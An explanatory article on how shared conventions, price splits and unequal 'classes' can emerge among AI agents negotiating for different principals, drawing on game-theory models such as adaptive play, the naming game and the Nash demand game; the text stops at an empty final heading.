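# How AI agents negotiating for different people settle on shared conventions

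## What is a convention, and what changes when AI agents negotiate for people?

An AI agent is software that makes offers, decisions or moves on behalf of a person or organisation, known as its principal. Most recent ones are language models with tools and written instructions. When agents for different principals meet repeatedly and want different things, they can fall into a regular pattern, such as one side always opening, a certain price being treated as normal, or a certain party giving way. Philosophers and economists call such a pattern a convention, and they worked out an account of it long before anyone applied it to software.

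Take a lane on a hill, wide enough for one vehicle. Every morning a delivery vehicle climbs it from a depot at the bottom, and a rival firm's vehicle comes down it from a depot at the top. Software drives both. They meet about halfway, where each has a gap to pull into. If one waits, the other drives straight through and the first follows a minute later. If both press on, they end up nose to nose. If both pull in, both sit there. Score an unhindered run as 2, a run with a wait as 1 and a blocked morning as 0, and the lane looks like this (the uphill firm's score comes first):

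| | Downhill vehicle waits | Downhill vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Uphill vehicle waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Uphill vehicle goes** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the uphill vehicle always waits. If it pressed on instead, its firm's payoff would drop from 1 to 0, and if the downhill vehicle started waiting too, its firm's payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Neither firm gains by changing alone, so the pattern holds. The opposite pattern, in which the downhill vehicle always waits, is stable for the same reason. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that the parties gain by matching their choices and more than one match is stable. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the same payoffs for "Telephone Tag", where a call drops and each speaker would rather the other paid to ring back. It classes the game as an impure coordination problem because the players'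 interests partly conflict. Here both firms want a settled pattern, but each wants the other to wait. Over 250 working days, "uphill waits" is worth 500 to the downhill firm and 250 to its rival.

Some arrangements treat the two firms alike. Each could choose at random, and if each vehicle presses on with probability two-thirds, neither firm can do better by changing its odds. This is fair but works badly, because the lane jams on five mornings in nine and each firm averages two-thirds of a point, less than it would get by always waiting while the other always went first. Taking turns by the date gives each firm an average of one and a half points, and neither has a reason to break the pattern on any given morning. A traffic light or a coin toss that both can see would work too. The economist Robert Aumann called these arrangements correlated equilibria because a shared signal links the players'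 choices.

### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention, on his account, if the following holds and is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on):

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
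3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers general conformity, so long as all but one at most are conforming;
5. everyone would equally prefer general conformity to some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, if all but one at most were conforming to that.

The fifth condition is that a different convention would also have worked, which is what makes conventions arbitrary. None of the conditions requires an agreement. People can stumble into a convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* puts it, and it can last simply because that suits everyone.

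Two of this definition's conditions fit rival firms poorly. Because their depots are at opposite ends, the firms rank the two patterns in opposite orders, so the third condition, read strictly, fails. If both firms sent vehicles up and down equally often, each would take both roles and neither would care much which pattern held. The fourth condition causes trouble whenever the parties are dividing something. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, two people face an item that either could fight for, and by custom whoever holds it keeps it. The custom is stable, yet the person who backs off would be very glad if the holder backed off too. Similarly, a buyer who regularly pays the going rate does not want the seller to stick to it. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf responded with analyses that, in effect, drop the fourth condition.

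The looser notion of convention is more useful for negotiating software. A convention is a shared pattern that each party follows because it expects the others to, where another pattern would also have been stable. An agent counts as expecting something if its move depends on a prediction of the other side's move, whether that prediction comes from a log of past meetings or from the text the model has just received. The agent doesn't need to be aware of the alternatives. The philosopher Tyler Burge made this point about people with the example of an isolated society whose language is conventional even though its members believe it is the only possible one.

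### Norms, rules and habits

An observer who sees the uphill vehicle wait every morning cannot tell from that alone why it waits. There are at least four possible explanations, and the right remedy depends on which applies.

| Pattern | Why the uphill vehicle waits | What would end the waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | It predicts that the other vehicle will come through | The other vehicle starts to wait |
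| Norm | Others also think it ought to wait, or punish it if it does not | Others stop expecting or punishing |
| Imposed rule | The council fines vehicles that do not wait | The council drops the rule or stops enforcing it |
| Trained-in habit | Training left the model with a tendency to wait | Retraining, or different instructions |

Keeping to a convention is in each party's immediate interest, while keeping to a norm often is not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Unloading parcels in a passing gap saves a firm time but delays everyone else, so if firms refrain, they have some reason beyond predicting that others will too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes that reason as a second layer of belief. People think that others conform, and also that others expect them to conform and may punish them if they don't. Lewis argued that conventions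 tend to develop this second layer on their own, because anyone who breaks one acts against the others' known wishes and is reproached. Margaret Gilbert, one of his critics, accepted the tendency but denied that it made "ought" part of what a convention is. Software gives her objection some support, since two agents could keep to a pattern for years without either being able to reproach the other.

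An imposed rule gives people a reason to comply whatever others do. In practice, drivers follow a road sign to avoid a fine but also because they expect other drivers to follow it, and this second reason may last long after the fines stop.

Habits cause the most trouble in research on AI because they can look like conventions. The *Social Norms* entry contrasts shared rules with brushing teeth in the morning, which everybody does, but not because their neighbours do. A language model may likewise offer an even split, or give way, in its first encounter. If two such agents divide a sum equally the first time they meet, they are following a habit and not a convention. Experimenters can tell the two apart by changing what the other party does, or by erasing the history, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

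A common habit does not even guarantee coordination. Two copies of a model that always yields would both pull in and wait until someone intervened. If training had instead left the model with a tendency to yield only when driving downhill, two copies would pass smoothly without any shared history.

### Surplus, fallback and division

Most negotiations involve a price. Suppose the downhill firm needs an extra van on Saturday and the uphill firm has one idle. A hire company would charge the downhill firm $100 for the same van, so it will pay its rival at most $100. The uphill firm could rent the van to someone else for $60, so it will accept no less. The $40 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both firms better off than no deal. At $80 each firm gains $20, while at $95 the uphill firm gains $35 and the downhill firm gains $5.

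A party's fallback is what it gets if talks fail, and it matters a great deal. If the hire company cuts its rate to $76, the downhill firm will now pay its rival at most $76. The surplus shrinks to $16, and an even split lowers the price from $80 to $68. The downhill firm gets this lower price because its alternative has improved, even though it negotiates no more skillfully than before.

Convention can largely determine the price within the range. "Meet in the middle" and "the owner's first price stands" are both stable customs. The second is stable because a hirer that predicts the owner will never go below $95 gains $5 by paying that price and nothing by walking away.

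Moving the price from $80 to $95 shifts $15 from one firm to the other and leaves the total surplus unchanged. Other terms can change the total. If the owner can hand over the van on Friday night at no cost, and the extra evening is worth $15 to the hirer, the surplus rises from $40 to $55. If the talks fail, the surplus is zero. Negotiation researchers distinguish creating value, which means raising the total, from claiming value, which means getting a larger share of it. They measure the two separately because a negotiator can be good at one and poor at the other. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues.

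A convention serves the public good to the extent that it yields a large total gain, does little harm to outsiders and divides the gain acceptably. In the lane example, both patterns yield three points a morning, so total gain gives no reason to prefer either. The effect on outsiders might. If one pattern makes a loaded van stop and pull away again on the slope under someone's bedroom window, the noise affects residents, and neither firm's score includes that. With prices, the outsiders are often the customers. If two hire companies' agents both hold out for $100, that convention may suit the companies while customers pay more.

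Division is the hard case because there is no agreed standard for it. Bicchieri and Alex Chavez ran a bargaining experiment in 2010 in which the proposer could offer a $5–$5 split, an $8–$2 split, or a coin toss between the two. The equal split can be called fair for its outcome, and the coin toss for its procedure. The *Social Norms* entry concludes that when two principles conflict, each person backs the one that favours them. In a trust game run by Erte Xiao and Bicchieri, one player could send money to another, who could then send some back. When both started with equal sums, most recipients returned something. When the sender started with twice as much, returning money would have widened the gap, and most recipients kept it. Firms arguing over who should wait in the lane would probably also back whichever principle favoured them.

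### What delegation to AI changes

Unlike the two human drivers in the lane, two AI agents negotiating with each other may be running the same model. A few companies supply the models behind a great many agents, so one model's quirk can affect both sides of a negotiation, and thousands of unrelated deals. Finding the same split everywhere therefore doesn't show that the agents learned it from one another.

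Human drivers also remember past encounters, whereas an AI agent has only the history that its operator stores. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the system at the shipping company Maersk obtained better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. At the other extreme, IEDP's *How AI can enhance negotiation skills* describes practice bots whose memory a trainer can wipe before repeating the test. An agent without memory treats a past partner as a new one, so any convention between them has to be preserved elsewhere, in contract records, published prices, or the other side's memory. If only one side remembers, it can learn where the other tends to give way, which seems to give it an advantage.

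INSEAD Knowledge distinguishes semi-automation, in which the agent consults a person before closing a deal, from automation, in which it closes alone. Maersk keeps a person at the end of the process, Revilla and Saenz found, while Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Even a careful person who approves contracts one at a time may miss a convention, such as their own agent always conceding first, because each price looks reasonable. Checking contracts against a mandate, the recorded limits that a principal gives an agent, would reveal a price above the ceiling but not a tendency for prices to drift towards it.

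The speed and volume of automated negotiation make all of this more pressing. Software can work out an acceptable price in milliseconds, while human buyers may email back and forth for days, according to *Negotiating with a robot* from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science. One bot can run 2,000 negotiations at a time, according to Human Progress' *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency share trading, and warn that people will often be unable to oversee it in real time. The lane supplies one precedent a day, while a bot with 2,000 talks under way could pass the lane's yearly total in a morning. Because conventions grow out of precedent (formal models of how they arise make this exact), a pattern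 might become established before anyone had reviewed it.

### Where agents already negotiate

Supplier contracts are the most established use. Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that the resulting terms are binding. Much of the work at Walmart and Maersk involves small vendors, whose contracts are too numerous for staff to negotiate one by one. According to self-reported figures from Pactum, a company that sells such systems, its fastest deal took 87 seconds and its largest was worth $140.5 million (Procurement Magazine, 2025). In these accounts, only the large company uses an AI agent, so they are good evidence that firms delegate bargaining to AI but much weaker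 evidence that agents bargain with each other.

Consumer agents mostly buy without bargaining. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 Walmart announced an Agent Gateway through which outside agents can shop at Walmart and Sam's Club, starting with a beta for companies and developers. Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). In both cases, the retailer decides whether outside agents may shop there and on what terms.

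Consumers' agents still haggle with each other mostly in trials, such as Anthropic's Project Deal. Loupia (2026) writes in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that a buyer's agent may soon settle the price of a second-hand bicycle with the seller's agent without checking with the buyer. Before releasing its own agents to bargain this way, Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

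## How can a convention form when nobody designs it?

On the first morning in the lane, neither firm's software has any record of the other, so whether the vehicles pass or jam is a matter of luck. A few months later, one vehicle may routinely wait for the other, though nobody told it to. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models of how this change happens. The agents in these models know little about their group and never discuss what the rule should be. They meet in pairs, see the result and adjust their behavior.

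### Adaptive play

The economist Peyton Young introduced the best-known of these models, adaptive play, in 1993. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, sets out how it works. In each round, chance picks one agent from each side of a market, say a buyer's and a seller's. Each agent then does the following:

1. It looks at a random sample of recent rounds, perhaps 10 of the last 50.
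2. It treats the sample as a fair picture of what the other side will do, and picks whatever would pay it most on average. This is its best reply.
3. Once in a while it does something else, by mistake or as an experiment.

The new round enters the record, the oldest one drops out, and chance picks another pair.

Suppose the agents close van-hire deals on one of two contract templates. Each side gains 2 if both bring template A and 1 if both bring B. If the templates differ, there is no deal and neither side gains. Everyone currently uses B. An agent that finds three stray As in its sample of ten expects 0.6 from bringing A (three chances in ten of gaining 2) and 0.7 from bringing B, so it stays with B. With four stray As, it expects 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B, so it switches. It therefore takes four errors for an agent to leave B. If everyone used A instead, it would take seven, because with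 six stray Bs an agent would still expect 0.8 from A and only 0.6 from B.

A new convention can start when buyers' agents mistakenly bring A in four rounds close together. If some sellers' agents then draw samples that include all four rounds, they bring A too. Their choices enter the record and begin to appear in the buyers' agents' samples, and A becomes the best reply on both sides. Usually, though, a stray A drops out of the record without changing any other agent's choice.

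The difference between four and seven errors is large because their probabilities multiply. If an agent brings the wrong template once in 100 rounds, the chance that four particular choices all go wrong is one in 100 million, and for seven it is one in 100 trillion. The group therefore escapes from B roughly a million times as readily as from A, and it spends nearly all its time at A. With one error in 1,000 rounds, the ratio is about a billion.

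This is the idea behind stochastic stability. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, writes ε for the probability of an error and μ(x) for the share of time the group spends in state x over the very long run. A state is stochastically stable if μ(x) stays above zero as ε shrinks towards zero. In the template example, A is stochastically stable and B is not.

If agents make no errors, the convention they settle on depends only on their history. *Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a teaching chapter, works through a small case with two equally good options, left and right, and a memory of two rounds. If both agents chose left two rounds ago and both chose right in the last round, the group settles permanently on right 80% of the time, because the older round drops out of memory first.

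Rare errors can overturn a convention, but this can take a very long time. In the same example, if agents choose at random once in 10,000 times, a group that starts on left has a 99% chance of being on left a million rounds later. The starting point stops mattering only after something like a trillion rounds. Larger groups can take longer still. Ellison and colleagues (2016) note that if the error rate is constant and agents reply to what the whole group is currently doing, the expected wait for the predicted convention grows exponentially with the population. Automated negotiators get through rounds quickly, but exponential growth soon makes the wait too long even for them, so in a large market the convention that happens to form first probably matters more than the one predicted for the long run.

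A laboratory experiment by Gallo, described in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young 2015), gives some support to the basic mechanism. Groups of six people acted as buyers and bargained over 17 tokens with a computerised seller that followed adaptive play with a 5% error rate. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand for four or more rounds in a row, which took 33 rounds on average. Because the seller was programmed to follow adaptive play, the experiment is a better test of whether people can settle on a shared demand against adaptive play than of whether they follow it themselves.

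### How a worse option can win

Template A, the better option, won because no side gained anything from a mismatch. Young proved that in such games the stable convention is always efficient, meaning no alternative would be better for every side. When some side still gains from a mismatch, the stable convention can be inefficient.

Suppose now that two hire firms' agents meet to pool spare vans, and each can reveal its booking schedule or withhold it. If both reveal, they fill nearly every van. An agent that reveals alone gives its rival an advantage and gets nothing for it. The payoffs are those of the "stag hunt" that Bokrantz analyses:

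| | Other agent reveals | Other agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reveals** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent withholds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual openness and mutual withholding are both stable, and mutual openness gives everyone twice the payoff. But if the group starts out open and an agent's sample of ten contains four stray refusals, the expected payoff is 2.4 for revealing and 2.6 for withholding, so the agent withholds. If the group starts out withholding, six stray disclosures still leave withholding ahead by the same margin, and the agent switches to revealing only when there are seven. It takes four errors to leave the better convention and seven to leave the worse one, the reverse of the template example. When errors are rare, the group spends nearly all its time withholding.

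The deciding factor is how much an agent could lose by guessing wrong. Withholding always yields at least 2, while revealing to a partner that withholds yields 0. Game theorists call withholding the risk-dominant option here. They score each convention by multiplying the losses the two players would each face if they abandoned it alone, which gives 1 × 1 for openness and 2 × 2 for withholding. For games with two players, two options and two strict equilibria, Young's theory implies that the convention with the lower score cannot be stochastically stable.

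A small change in the payoffs would reverse the outcome. If an agent that reveals alone received 1.5 instead of 0, it would take seven errors to leave openness and only four to leave secrecy, even though the payoffs from the two conventions would not change.

### Keeping whatever has paid best

An agent in adaptive play has to know the payoffs and see what others chose. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, showed that software agents can settle on a convention with less information. They imagined factory robots that must start using one of two attachment widgets. Either widget works, but parts built with different widgets need an expensive conversion before they fit together. The widgets came on the market after the robots did, so no programmer could have told the robots which to use.

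Shoham and Tennenholtz did not allow their rules to name any particular option or agent. Under the rule they studied most, highest cumulative reward, an agent switches actions only if the other action has brought a larger total payoff within the period it remembers. Suppose a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1. If a robot has tried the first widget three times and matched once, its total for that widget is −1. Its total for the untried second widget is 0, so it switches. In a game with two options and these payoffs, the rule is equivalent to choosing the option the agent has seen others use more often.

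They proved that a group following this rule will, with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes, reach a convention within some finite number of meetings and then never leave it. The proof describes a run of meetings that could begin at any time. Two agents that agree keep meeting each other until everyone else's memory has emptied. One of them then meets a third agent, which adopts their convention, meets its partner again, then meets a fourth, and so on through the group. Any such run is very unlikely, but over enough meetings one is almost certain to occur.

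That gives little indication of how long a real group would need, and most of the paper is about speed. Under any rule based on an agent's own experience, *n* agents need at least on the order of *n* log *n* meetings to agree, because random pairing takes about that long to include everyone even once. In simulations, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to this limit. With a memory covering the last 3*n* meetings in the group, all agents agreed within 3*n* log *n* meetings. For 100 agents, that is about 1,400 meetings, or 28 per agent (using natural logarithms).

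Agents sometimes agree on a convention faster when they forget past experience. Shoham and Tennenholtz simulated groups of 100 agents, stopping each run after 800 meetings. More than 85% of the agents had agreed by then in 3,010 of 4,000 runs when they kept their full history, and in 3,298 of 4,000 when each agent erased its history every time it changed its action. Old experience can mislead an agent because the group has changed since. But agents need some evidence to go on, and erasing everyone's history at frequent fixed intervals slowed agreement down.

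For matching games, the proof covers only options that are equally good. It would apply to two templates worth the same, but it doesn't show whether a better template would beat a worse one. The proof also covers the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. The rule eventually leads everyone to cooperate in that game, but in the simulations it took so long that the authors judged it useless for most practical purposes.

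### The naming game

In the naming game, a model that physicists have studied closely, agents have to agree on a name for an object. Each agent starts with an empty list of candidate names. Each round pairs a random speaker with a random listener. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists. Otherwise, the listener adds it.

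At first almost nothing matches, and the lists grow as new names spread. For a while many names are about equally common. Then one gets slightly ahead by chance. It produces more matches than its rivals, and each match removes those rivals from two lists, which makes the next match more likely. After a long period of little apparent change, the group switches to a single name quite suddenly. Nobody could have predicted which name would win, because all were equally good. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, call this symmetry breaking, and their language models also reached agreement in a version of the game.

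People also form conventions without a designer, and who meets whom affects how. In an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli that Young describes, groups of 24 to 96 people played 25 rounds. In each round, paired players saw the same face and typed a name for it at the same time, earning a reward if the names matched. In some groups, any two members could meet. These groups had more mismatches early on, but in the example Young shows, one name was dominant by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. In other groups, people sat on a virtual ring and met only their four nearest neighbours. By round 10, the ring in Young's example had split into five local conventions, with disputed borders between them. Negotiating agents that deal mainly within their own platform or region could plausibly end up divided in the same way.

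### How many holdouts it takes to change a convention

Change can come from a committed minority as well as from scattered errors. A committed minority is a subgroup that always plays one option, whatever the others do. Critical-mass theory predicts that such a group has very little effect until it reaches a certain share of the population, and that above that share it gets everyone else to switch to its option.

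Estimates of that share vary widely. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) cites simulations of language conventions that put the share at 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership that suggest 30% or even 40%. Ashery and colleagues mention observational work in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off large changes in language and society.

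Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Members were paired at random and tried to give a face the same name, winning money if they matched and losing some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. Where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25% to 31%, 72% to 100% of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed to change the name was 21%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

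Memory helps to explain why the change is so abrupt. Most participants behaved as if they chose the name that had been most common in their last dozen or so meetings. Suppose that everyone remembers exactly 12 meetings and that confederates are 15% of the people they meet. About one person in 1,500 will remember the new name from a majority of those meetings. If confederates are 25%, about one in 70 will. Each person who switches also exposes others to the new name, so above some point switching becomes self-reinforcing.

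Memory length may also explain part of the gap between the 10% and 25% thresholds. In the naming game, a listener drops the old name after hearing a new one twice in a row, whereas a person who remembers the last 12 meetings needs to hear it about seven times. The model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data predicts a lower threshold when people remember fewer than five meetings. When they remember more than 100, the threshold rises but stays well below 50%.

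Ten groups are not many, and the researchers say that 25% is not universal. Their participants' only reason to keep the old name was money, which probably made it easier to replace. The evidence that a sharp threshold exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact position. In their model, the threshold hardly depends on population size, so in a market of 10,000 similar agents the critical mass would be about 2,400. A software supplier with a quarter of the market could reach that number by changing one default setting.

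### Agents that share a model or forget

The models differ in what they take an agent to know, and this affects how well they carry over to AI.

| Model | What an agent remembers | How it chooses | Who meets whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive play | Nothing of its own; it samples a common record | Best reply, with rare errors | One agent from each side, at random |
| Highest cumulative reward | Its own actions and payoffs | Switches if the other action has paid more | Random pairs |
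| Naming game | Names it has heard and not deleted | Says a name from its list | Random pairs, or neighbours on a network |

Agents that start every deal with no memory cannot form a convention under highest cumulative reward or in the naming game. Under highest cumulative reward, both options always stand at zero, so an agent never has a reason to switch. In the naming game, its list is always empty. Adaptive play can produce a convention among such agents if they can read a common record of past deals. An operator that wipes the history can also keep each agent's last action. Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents kept theirs at each restart and could still converge, though more slowly when restarts were frequent.

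Shared models cause a different problem. Adaptive play treats errors as independent, which makes seven of them much rarer than four. But if one company's model runs most of the agents, a faulty update could make thousands of them bring the wrong template at once, and seven errors would then be about as likely as four. Bokrantz describes a variant of adaptive play, due to Hurkens, that has a similar effect. In this variant an agent can draw the same past round several times, so one error may be enough to fill its sample. Both conventions then remain possible however rare errors become, and the theory no longer favours the risk-dominant one.

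Identical agents can also fail to settle. Suppose both firms in the lane run the same model on the same complete log of the last ten mornings, and so far both vehicles have always waited. Each agent predicts that the other will wait, so both go, and they jam. They keep jamming until the log shows seven mornings on which the other vehicle went. Waiting then looks better, at 0.7 against 0.6, so both wait. After four mornings of waiting, both go for another seven, and the cycle never ends. Bokrantz gives a general argument for a nearly identical game. In Young's model, agents escape the cycle because each draws its own partial sample, so they eventually see different things and act differently. Choosing a template is easier for identical agents, because two copies of one model may well bring the same one to their first meeting out of trained habit.

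Differences between agents can also keep them from settling on a shared convention. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) proves that mismatches cannot persist in a stable state if every agent samples the same number of past plays. If some agents sample more than others, many coordination games have stable states with mismatches, and under certain payoffs most pairs fail to match. Agents might get stuck in this way if their firms store different lengths of history for them.

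All of these models also assume that nobody tries to steer the group. Young considers this reasonable for a large population whose members meet at random, but less so for small groups, where one prominent member may be able to introduce a new norm. Supplier negotiations are more like the small groups, because a large retailer is on one side of every deal its bot negotiates. The retailer can accept losing some deals this month if that teaches its suppliers what to expect.

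## Why can a stable convention give one side more than the other?

The van-hire deal, with its $40 surplus and its price range of $60 to $100, could be repeated across a whole market in which software bargains for every hirer and every owner. Economists use the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, to study how such a market divides its gains. The hirer's agent and the owner's agent each name a share of the surplus at the same time. If the two shares add up to no more than the surplus, each side gets what its agent named. Otherwise there is no deal and both get nothing.

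Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, allow only three demands: 30%, 50% and 70%. The payoffs, with the first agent's share listed first, are:

| | Second agent demands 70 | Second agent demands 50 | Second agent demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent demands 70** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **First agent demands 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
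| **First agent demands 30** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Three of the nine outcomes are stable: 50–50, 70–30 and 30–70. An agent that expects its partner to demand 70 does best by demanding 30, because demanding more would get it nothing. If agents can choose their demands in finer steps, every full division of the surplus is stable for the same reason, even one that gives owners $39 of the $40. So a price lasting for years is no evidence that it is fair.

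### What better information is worth

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), Peyton Young worked out which of these splits a market would favour in the long run. His agents use adaptive play, which means they respond to a sample of past demands and make rare errors. The favoured split depends on how much of the past each side can see.

Suppose the record holds the last 500 deals. Hirers' agents sample 200 of them and owners' agents sample 100. The going price is $80, which gives each side a gain of $20. Then some owners' agents mistakenly demand a gain of $21. A hirer's agent that finds these demands in its sample can keep asking for $20 and lose those deals, or ask for $19 and lose none. Asking for $19 is at least as good once one in 20 of the sampled demands is for $21, which takes ten errors in a sample of 200. When hirers' agents make the same mistake, only five errors in an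 owner's agent's sample of 100 have the same effect. The price therefore moves in the hirers' favour more easily than in the owners'.

The price stops falling before the owners' gain reaches zero. As their gain shrinks, each further dollar they give up is a larger share of it, so it takes more errors to make them accept a lower price. At $73.33, the hirers gain $26.67 and the owners $13.33, and either side would give way after about seven and a half errors. Fewer errors would dislodge any other price, so when errors are rare the market stays at $73.33 nearly all the time.

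The general rule is a formula. Let *x* be the hirers' share of the surplus, *u* and *v* the value that hirers and owners place on their gains (with no deal worth zero), and *a* and *b* the fractions of the record that they sample. The long-run convention is the split that maximises

*u*(*x*)^*a* × *v*(1 − *x*)^*b*.

Economists call this the weighted, or asymmetric, Nash bargaining solution. If each extra dollar is worth the same as the last, and the sampling fractions are 0.4 and 0.2, the solution is the *x* that maximises *x*^0.4 × (1 − *x*)^0.2. At the maximum, 0.4/*x* equals 0.2/(1 − *x*), so *x* is two-thirds.

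The result depends on several conditions. Each side must sample less than half the record, according to the restatement of Young's model in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994). This guarantees that the market reaches some convention. All agents on one side must sample the same fraction and value money the same way, and an extra dollar must never be worth more than the one before it. Demands must move in small steps, and errors must be rare but possible in any direction.

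Only the ratio of the two fractions affects the split, so if hirers and owners both double their data, the price stays at $73.33 even though both have paid for the extra data.

A firm that buys records of past deals for its own agent may not change the convention either. Gallo (2011), in *Bargaining and social structure*, extended Young's model to agents that hear about past deals through a network of contacts, and proved that the terms for everyone on a side depend on that side's worst-informed agents. Those agents are the first to give way to the other side's errors, and the rest of the market then adjusts to them. If one hirer's agent sampled only 50 deals while the others still sampled 200, the long-run price would rise from $73.33 to $86.67 for every hirer. A retailer that does all its purchasing through one system with many records avoids this problem, but its suppliers each use their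 own agent, and at least one of those agents is probably poorly informed.

Gallo looked for this effect in prices from New York's Fulton fish market, where white sellers charged Asian buyers significantly less than white buyers for the same fish. Sociological studies describe Asian immigrants' networks as very dense, so news of prices should travel faster among Asian buyers. The gap appeared only after a few hours of trading, during which prices became more uniform among Asian buyers but not among white buyers. Both patterns fit the theory, although nobody mapped who was talking to whom, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, found cleaner support in a laboratory experiment that assigned people to four different networks. They got better deals in networks that were dense or that gave members similar numbers of contacts.

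### Nerves, patience and a way out

An agent that badly wants to avoid losing a deal gives way sooner. Suppose hirers value their gains by the square root, so that the first few dollars count for much more than the last few. At a price of $80, each hirer's agent now gives way after about five errors in its sample of 200, instead of ten. That cancels the advantage of having twice as much data, and the long-run split returns to 50–50. In a different model by the economist Rasmusen, players choose how tough to be, and toughness risks a breakdown. The more risk-averse player again gets the smaller share.

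A firm with cash in the bank has an advantage because it can treat a failed deal as a minor loss. It can also wait longer, and in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, the side that minds delay less gets more. But the firm benefits only if its agent bargains accordingly. A prompt that stresses closing the deal on any terms could make a wealthy firm's agent concede as readily as a poor one's.

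Persistence in claiming leftover surplus can reduce a side's long-run share. Agastya considered what happens when the two demands leave part of the surplus unclaimed. Suppose owners' agents pick up half of anything left over and hirers' agents pick up none. This helps the owners in any single deal, but in the long run they end up with a third of the surplus, even if both sides are equally well informed. Lowering its demand by a dollar costs an owner's agent only 50 cents whenever the hirer hasn't raised its own, because the agent recovers the other half, so it gives way after half as many errors. A firm might well pay for software that is good at recovering small extras at the end of a negotiation without noticing that this makes the software quicker to concede at the start.

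A better fallback works more simply, because the formula divides only what a deal adds to the two sides' fallbacks. Suppose the hire company's rate falls to $76, leaving a surplus of $16. Hirers with twice the owners' data still get two-thirds of the surplus, so the price drops from $73.33 to $65.33 and the owners' gain drops from $13.33 to $5.33. A firm can improve its fallback by signing a standing contract with a second supplier or keeping a spare van, and this lowers the price even if the firm never uses either.

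### How a meaningless label can create classes

Inequality can also arise between agents that are alike in all relevant respects. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) shows this for a hiring market, where equally deserving workers playing a bargaining game can settle on unequal wages. Axtell and colleagues earlier showed how a whole population can drift into such inequality.

The agents play the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70. Each has a visible tag, dark or light, that doesn't affect its abilities or the rules it follows. An agent remembers what its most recent opponents of each colour demanded, and makes the demand that would have got it the most against those of the colour it is now facing. A fraction of the time, it picks a demand at random.

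Suppose a few light agents happen to meet several dark agents that demand 70. If more than 40% of the dark opponents a light agent remembers demanded 70, and the rest demanded 50, it does better on average by asking for 30. Dark agents then start to remember light opponents that asked for 30. Once more than five in seven of the light opponents a dark agent remembers asked for 30, and the rest asked for 50, it does better on average by demanding 70 than 50. Those demands give light agents even more reason to ask for 30.

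In one run with 50 agents of each colour, unequal treatment between the colours took 225 periods to emerge. Each agent bargained about once per period, and negotiating software might make 225 deals in an afternoon. Agents of the same colour split evenly with one another, but dark agents got 70 from light ones. In another run, dark agents again dominated after 260 periods and shared equally among themselves, while light agents fought one another over every division. Other runs, with different random starting points, ended in equal treatment between the colours.

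Equal sharing is more stable in the very long run because, with these payoffs, it takes a larger share of errors to upset it. An agent abandons equal sharing only when more than 40% of the demands it remembers are 70s, whereas a dark agent in the class system switches to 50 once about 29% of the light agents it remembers have asked for 50. But it can take an extremely long time for enough of these errors to occur. Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long classes last, because they almost never saw one end in a small population of ten agents of each colour with an error rate of 10%.

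An AI agent's tag might be its principal's name or the recognisable style of the AI model it runs on. A company can pay for an identity that others recognise, but in this bargaining model other agents are as likely to demand 70 from an agent with that tag as to accept 30. To profit from the tag, the company would have to influence the early rounds, for instance by holding out for 70, even when that lost it deals, until others came to expect it. Without tags, the agents cannot form classes because they cannot tell whom to favour.

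### Why fast learners often lose

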